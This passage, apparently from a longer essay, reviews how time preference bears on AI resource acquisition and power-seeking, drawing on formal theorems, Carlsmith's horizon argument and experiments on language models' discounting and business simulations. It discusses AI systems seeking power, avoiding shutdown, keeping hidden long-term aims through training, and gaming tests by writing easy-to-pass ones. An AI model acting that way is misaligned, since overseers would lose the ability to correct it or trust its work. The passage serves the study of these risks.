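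Newcomers can limit the patient agent's share too. Suppose newcomers with a discount rate of 5 per cent arrive every year, bringing resources equal to 1 per cent of the existing total. The patient agent's share then levels off at two-thirds. If the newcomers bring 3 per cent or more, its share falls towards zero, although its own stock keeps growing at 8 per cent a year.

Impatient agents may have other reasons to hold resources. In Suen's model, households value wealth for its own sake, for example because it brings status, so they keep some even when the interest rate is below their discount rate. In the long run, all households hold wealth, and the more patient ones hold more. With differences in discount rates and education, the model produces inequality close to that of the United States. An agent that valued control over resources as an end in itself would similarly keep resources that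 its discount rate alone would lead it to use up.

We can therefore infer that resources will end up with patient agents only if rivals' other circumstances are similar and remain so for a long time. Over a few decades, returns are likely to matter more than patience. At the high returns estimated for an automated economy, an agent whose return was even 10 percentage points higher than its rival's could overcome a large disadvantage in patience.

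### Why natural selection can favour discounting

Natural selection often favours a positive discount rate over complete patience. According to Levine and colleagues, Alan Rogers argued in 1994 that evolution would select for no discounting in decisions that affect only the decision-maker. But a child carries half of a parent's genes, so when a decision affects a child, selection should favour parents who value a benefit to their child half as much as an equal benefit to themselves. If the child receives the benefit 30 years later, this halving corresponds to a discount rate of about 2.3 per cent a year.

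Population growth and mortality can also make selection favour discounting, as in the earlier example of an animal deciding when to breed.

Success means wealth in the market selection argument and descendants in the natural selection argument. A trader that uses resources early has less left to compound, but an animal that uses energy to breed early gains offspring that can themselves multiply, so its use of energy is also a kind of reinvestment.

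Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call their models "distinctly not biological" because markets have no clear counterpart to genes or their transmission. Their traders live forever with fixed preferences, and only wealth moves between them. An agent that made copies of itself with the same goal could be subject to selection by both wealth and reproduction. If the copies earned resources and made further copies, making them early could increase the combined growth of the agent and its copies, even if it left the original agent with fewer resources.

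## Time preference in reinforcement learning and in language models

The agents in the earlier examples had known discount rates, but AI systems do not come with one. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, developers choose a discount factor for training, but the finished system may value the future differently. A language model has no stated time preference. Some researchers have tried to prove which agents would seek resources, given assumptions about how they value time. Others have asked language models to choose between sooner and later rewards.

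### Proofs that put no cost on delay

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to prove Omohundro's claim that agents with very different goals would acquire resources. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to the regions and acts in them, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent decides when to stop, and the value of a history depends only on its final state. A plan that takes ten steps is therefore no better than one that takes ten million if both end in the same state.

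The central notion is a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that needs some resources to start but returns more than it uses. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a certain region but could take a cheap lunch there, using only resources that would otherwise lie idle. If the proceeds would let it reach a better final state than it otherwise could, every best plan takes new resources from that region. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as it would lose less there than it would gain elsewhere.

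Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Suppose a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and yields 10 a year for 25 years. An agent that values only the final state should build it, because it ends up 150 units ahead. If the agent instead uses energy as it arrives, and an extra unit is worth the same to it in any year before discounting, the panel is worthwhile only at an annual discount rate below about 9 per cent. The formal definition of a cheap lunch leaves out this wait. Every step must return at least the resources that went into it, so a solar panel qualifies only if a single step is long enough for the panel to return the energy used to make it.

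Even a small penalty for delay could change the outcome of their worked example, in which ordered bits serve as fuel. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region for a unit of energy, and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about, so it burns practically every bit in a region it doesn't care about. Suppose that region holds 1,000 bits and the agent can create one new 1 per step, starting from none. If the final payoff lost 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, the agent would stop after about 100 steps and leave about 900 bits unburned.

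The theorems therefore support the claim that a patient enough agent would eventually take the resources. Whether it would do so within a year or a thousand years depends on assumptions the model does not contain.

### Power and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do take delay into account. Their agents move among a finite number of states, collect a reward in each and weight later rewards by the discount factor γ. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

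power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total − reward for the present state)

The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. The formula leaves out the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it.

The main example is an agent at a junction with three one-way exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the others lead to a left room and a right room, each with an entrance, an upper position and a lower position. In the right room, the agent can stay in either the upper or the lower position. In the left room, it can stay in the lower position but must leave the upper one after each visit. The reward for each position is a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the power of an agent that has shut down or has reached the lower position in one of the rooms.

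| Position | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Right room | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead has equal power in the two rooms, because each lets it choose the better of two places. A patient agent wants to stay in the better place permanently, but in the left room, if the better place is the upper one, the agent can be there only every other step.

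Patience also changes which exit the agent takes. With γ near 0, only the reward just beyond each exit matters, so each exit is best for a third of randomly chosen goals. With γ near 1, only the places where the agent can settle matter. The right room is then best for about 47 per cent of goals, the left room for 29 per cent and shutdown for 24 per cent. The shift would be much greater in a larger environment. If a patient agent could settle in any of a thousand equally accessible states, including shutdown, shutdown would be best for about one goal in a thousand.

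Even for a patient agent, the action that leads to more power is sometimes the wrong choice. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, with γ at 1, one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67. But the first action is best for only a third of goals, because for the others the additional options are a detour.

These agents have no stock of resources and earn no return on reinvestment, so the model cannot show whether an agent is patient enough for growth to be worthwhile. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that this goes well beyond the theorems, which support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

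Thorstad also gives a counterexample in which an agent gains many options but no resources. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. A real agent might see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, but in that case the number of states is also a poor guide to what it will do about shutdown.

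Tarsney objects that earlier theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards, which is only one kind of goal. Turner and colleagues' model does assume this, but in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model the agent values only the final state. Agents in Tarsney's own model also value only final outcomes. An outcome could include its date, so a thousand paperclips in 2030 would be a different outcome from a thousand in 2050. But Tarsney assumes complete ignorance about which outcomes an agent prefers, so his randomly chosen agents would be as likely to favour the later date as the earlier one.

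Tarsney proves that if additional resources widen an agent's options in every direction, nearly any agent will accept some small risk to get them. How much risk it will accept depends on its goal, and so would how long it is willing to wait. He expects the pursuit of power to be most predictable in agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that gradually builds up resources among strong rivals doesn't have that chance for most of the time it is growing.

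### How long a horizon has to be

A time limit on an agent's goal can remove the reason to seek power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) includes an adequate temporal horizon as a condition for power-seeking, meaning that an AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead to have time both to gain power and to use it. If an AI has to fetch coffee within five minutes, taking over the world doesn't help unless it can do so in that time. In a later essay, Carlsmith applies the condition to a more modest kind of power-seeking. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

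How long the horizon must be depends on how quickly the AI can act, as it did for growth. If an agent doesn't discount the future and gets logarithmic value from using resources continuously, it enlarges its stock only if its horizon is longer than about 1.44 doubling times. With five minutes left, it would do so only if its resources could double in less than three and a half minutes.

The timing of the payoff can matter more than the length of the horizon. Carlsmith gives helping a company grow over the next five years as an example of a useful long task. At a return of 10 per cent, an agent that used resources continuously over that period would have no reason to build up its stock first, because doing so is only worthwhile over a horizon of more than ten years. But an agent that cared only about the company's size at the end of the five years would reinvest everything until then. Many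 business tasks are of this second kind, so a short deadline alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will have little interest in growth.

Carlsmith thinks the time horizon is a weak point in the classic arguments about AI risk. Developers will want systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, which is some reason to expect horizons of about a year. That doesn't support a common assumption in the classic arguments, that an AI will care about the whole future of the reachable universe. In the later essay he finds no strong commercial case for AI systems with unlimited horizons, and he thinks many tasks are too short to encourage large-scale resource-gathering.

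A reader who commented on the 2024 essay doubted that people would want strict time limits. Coffee that takes five minutes and one second might be much better than coffee that takes five, and an AI might make far more money in 13 months than in 12. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it supports some flexibility around a deadline more than concern for the distant future. A system could give gradually less weight to results after the deadline and still give no weight to results in the next century.

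### Training discounts and learned aims

One reason developers can't simply set an AI system's patience by choosing γ is that γ applies to steps, whose length in real time varies. At a γ of 0.99, the weight of a reward halves every 69 steps, which is little more than a minute if a step lasts a second and about ten weeks if it lasts a day. For the weight to fall by only 2 per cent a year with one-second steps, γ would have to be within a billionth of 1.

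The discount factor γ determines which actions training strengthens. With a γ of 0.99, an action that leads to a reward 500 steps later gets less than 1 per cent of the credit it would get for an immediate reward, so such training will rarely teach a system to make investments that take that long to pay off. But the system may end up with aims that nobody specified, and those aims can have a different time preference or none.

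Long-term aims could arise because training selects systems only by how they behave during training. Suppose one system aims to do today's task well, and another aims to make a company prosper for decades and does today's task well because that helps. Both earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the first. Long-term aims could also arise because useful rules may have no time limit. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless and takes this to include avoiding harm in the distant future, although its designers never intended that.

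However, pursuing a long-term aim usually means giving something up in the short term. If the second system diverted any effort from today's task to the company's future, it would get less reward, and training would tend to weaken the aim. This would not happen if the system recognized that doing today's task well is its best long-term strategy for now. So training removes long-term aims most reliably from systems that act on them immediately.

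Thorstad accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal but doubts that the errors will be extreme in capable systems with broad training. Many of the known examples involve very simple agents. One agent that was supposed to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, so it cut them down as fast as possible. In new surroundings, this destroyed the forest. The agent was too impatient for its new circumstances, so errors in what a system learns can shorten its horizon as well as lengthen it.

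### Deliberately short-sighted training

Some researchers deliberately try to make training short-sighted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward each action for its immediate result but not for later results, as if γ were 0. An overseer also rewards actions that look useful for later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, writing the tests earned no credit for the program's later success, and the model did not learn to make them easy.

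A system trained in this way could still reinvest if the overseer judged the investment sensible. Training would not teach it to pursue long plans whose benefits the overseer could not see. Some of those plans are harmful and others are very good, so the method may give up some performance for safety. The method also affects only what this stage of training strengthens, so short-sighted rewards may leave in place any long-term aims that a model has already picked up from human writing.

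A short horizon can also be dangerous in itself. Thorstad discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. To test millions of chemical compounds fast enough, it gives every living person tumours. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that language models take instructions less literally than the system in the example does, but a reply in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act if it could carry out the plan.

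### How language models answer questions about delay

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four language models a questionnaire psychologists use with people. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of days or months. The answers give an estimate of k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve. The delays are measured in days, so k is a rate per day and the weight on money a year away is 1/(1 + 365k). The table adds that weight and the constant yearly rate that would produce it.

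| Respondent | k | Weight on money after a year | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 63% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 52% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, answering as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 40% | 91% |
| People in a comparison group | 0.013 | 17% | 175% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 10% | 231% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models discount three to eight times less steeply than people. They call this extreme patience, but a rate of 46 per cent a year is far above ordinary interest rates. It is also above the average of about 33 per cent a year in the meta-analysis that Growiec and Prettner cite, and by that standard the models would be less patient than people. The questionnaire uses small sums and short delays, and extending its curve to a full year may exaggerate how steeply people discount larger sums. The comparison therefore holds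 for this questionnaire but perhaps not for others.

A closer test of the two Qwen models gave very different results. For each question, the researchers raised the later sum until the model switched to it or the sum reached 20 times the immediate one. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and an average of 0.076. Both figures are higher than the 0.013 for people, so the model looks less patient than people on this test, although it looked more patient on the other. Qwen3-8B switched on only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

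Asking the smaller model to reason before answering made its answers worse. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it cited possible inflation as a reason not to wait. On another question, while playing the heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was one dollar higher. It gave almost identical reasons both times, all in favor of taking the money now. A single discount rate summarizes such answers poorly.

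### Thirty models and a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models take account of a stated horizon. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. The prompts named either no horizon or one of nine, from one month to 50 years. The researchers also varied the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation, which made 960 prompts per model.

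If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so a model that takes the horizon into account should choose it. The strongest models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B did so only 24 per cent of the time. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 50 per cent because it almost always picked whichever option was presented first.

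Claude models chose the earlier sum at every horizon below ten years and switched at ten to the later sum, which arrives after exactly ten years. The researchers attribute this to a simple cutoff rule rather than reasoning about what could arrive in time. That conclusion seems too strong, because an agent that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point. Better evidence for it is that the smaller Claude models' answers, unlike Opus 4.7's, depended on the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. Changing when the later sum arrives would show whether a model's cutoff moves with it.

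When the prompt included no time horizon, several models strongly favoured the later sum. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it 96 per cent of the time, Opus 4.7 94 per cent and GPT-5.4 88 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 55 per cent of the time, but this reflects the order of the options rather than a balanced preference. It chose the later sum 94 per cent of the time when that option came second and 17 per cent when it came first.

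Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months means discounting money at less than about 17 per cent a year. GPT-5.4 chose the later sum in 62.5 per cent of cases when it was $100,000 and in every case when it was larger, as expected of an agent that weighs amount against delay. Qwen3-4B chose the $100,000 in 97 per cent of cases. Its questionnaire answers imply that it should have waited only for at least about $139,000, and its average in the closer test implies a minimum of about $374,000. These choices don't fit any one of its estimated discount curves.

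The researchers also looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model's internal activity represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but just before the model begins its reply, this graded representation becomes a two-way preference for sooner or later. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended writing, the same method shifted the model between dealing with urgent problems and planning strategically, though stronger versions made the text worse. Developers may be able to adjust how far ahead a model appears to look without retraining it, but the method has not yet been shown to change long-run behaviour.

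### Why choices about money do not reveal the discount rate

Even perfectly consistent choices about money would not reveal an agent's discount rate on value, because they also reflect how fast the agent expects its use of resources to grow. The figure of 46 per cent a year for Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B could come from an agent with logarithmic value and no impatience that expects its use to grow by 46 per cent a year, or equally from one that expects no growth and discounts value at 46 per cent a year.

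A more basic doubt is whether a language model's answers describe the model at all. A model answering a questionnaire receives no money and has nothing to spend it on. It may be predicting what a sensible person, or the person in the prompt, would say. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user and to reason first, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 questions, although real heroin patients discount more steeply than other people. Its answers seem to follow a story about recovering from addiction. It wrote that waiting might support its recovery, and on one question it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once because this might help with impulse control.

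*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that larger language models' choices between sums of money at different dates fit a hyperbolic curve better than a constant discount rate. People's choices follow the same curve, so the models may have learned it from human writing. The result also doesn't show that a model would abandon its own plans, because uncertainty about a hazard produces the same curve even in an agent whose plans are consistent over time.

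A better test would offer a system something it appears to value for its own sake and that nobody can lend, store or invest. If a system seems to care about how many people it helps, researchers could let it choose between helping 100 people now and 110 people in a year, with equal certainty and equal benefit to each person. If helping the first group did not enable it to help others later, its choice would depend much less on growth and interest. The researchers would also have to check that the system gave the same answer when they reversed the order of the options, and that it acted on that answer when the choice was real.

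### Language models that run a business

Simulated businesses let researchers observe how language models use resources over time, rather than rely only on what the models say. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods from suppliers and sets prices. Its score is its final net worth. Buying stock is a form of reinvestment, because the sales pay for further orders.

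Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in the original tests, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. But Claude ended its worst run with slightly less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and they rarely recovered. These results are for models from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

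A high score shows that a model can make resources grow, but not that it is patient. The model can spend money only on the business, and only its final net worth counts. Any agent with this goal should reinvest wherever the return is positive, whatever its discount rate. A growing pile of unspent cash doesn't show a lack of interest in growth either. A single machine has limited space and customers, so extra stock soon earns nothing.

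The failed runs also matter for growth because compounding requires an agent to act consistently over a long period. One of Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking is that an AI is consistent enough to carry out its plans. If a model had a 1 per cent chance each day of permanently losing track of its business, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. A model that accounted for this risk would have reason to use its resources early, as it would if someone might shut it down.

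To measure patience, researchers would have to give the model something to spend money on before the simulation ends. They could ask it to do as much good as it can by donating to a charity on any day it likes, while the rest of its money stays in a business whose return they control. If the model valued each day's donation logarithmically and had a constant discount rate, it would donate the same share of its holdings each day whether the business earned 1 or 2 per cent a day. If it also knew when the simulation would end, the share would rise as that date approached. The description of the charity could also affect the share, so researchers would need to repeat the test with several descriptions before attributing the result to the model.
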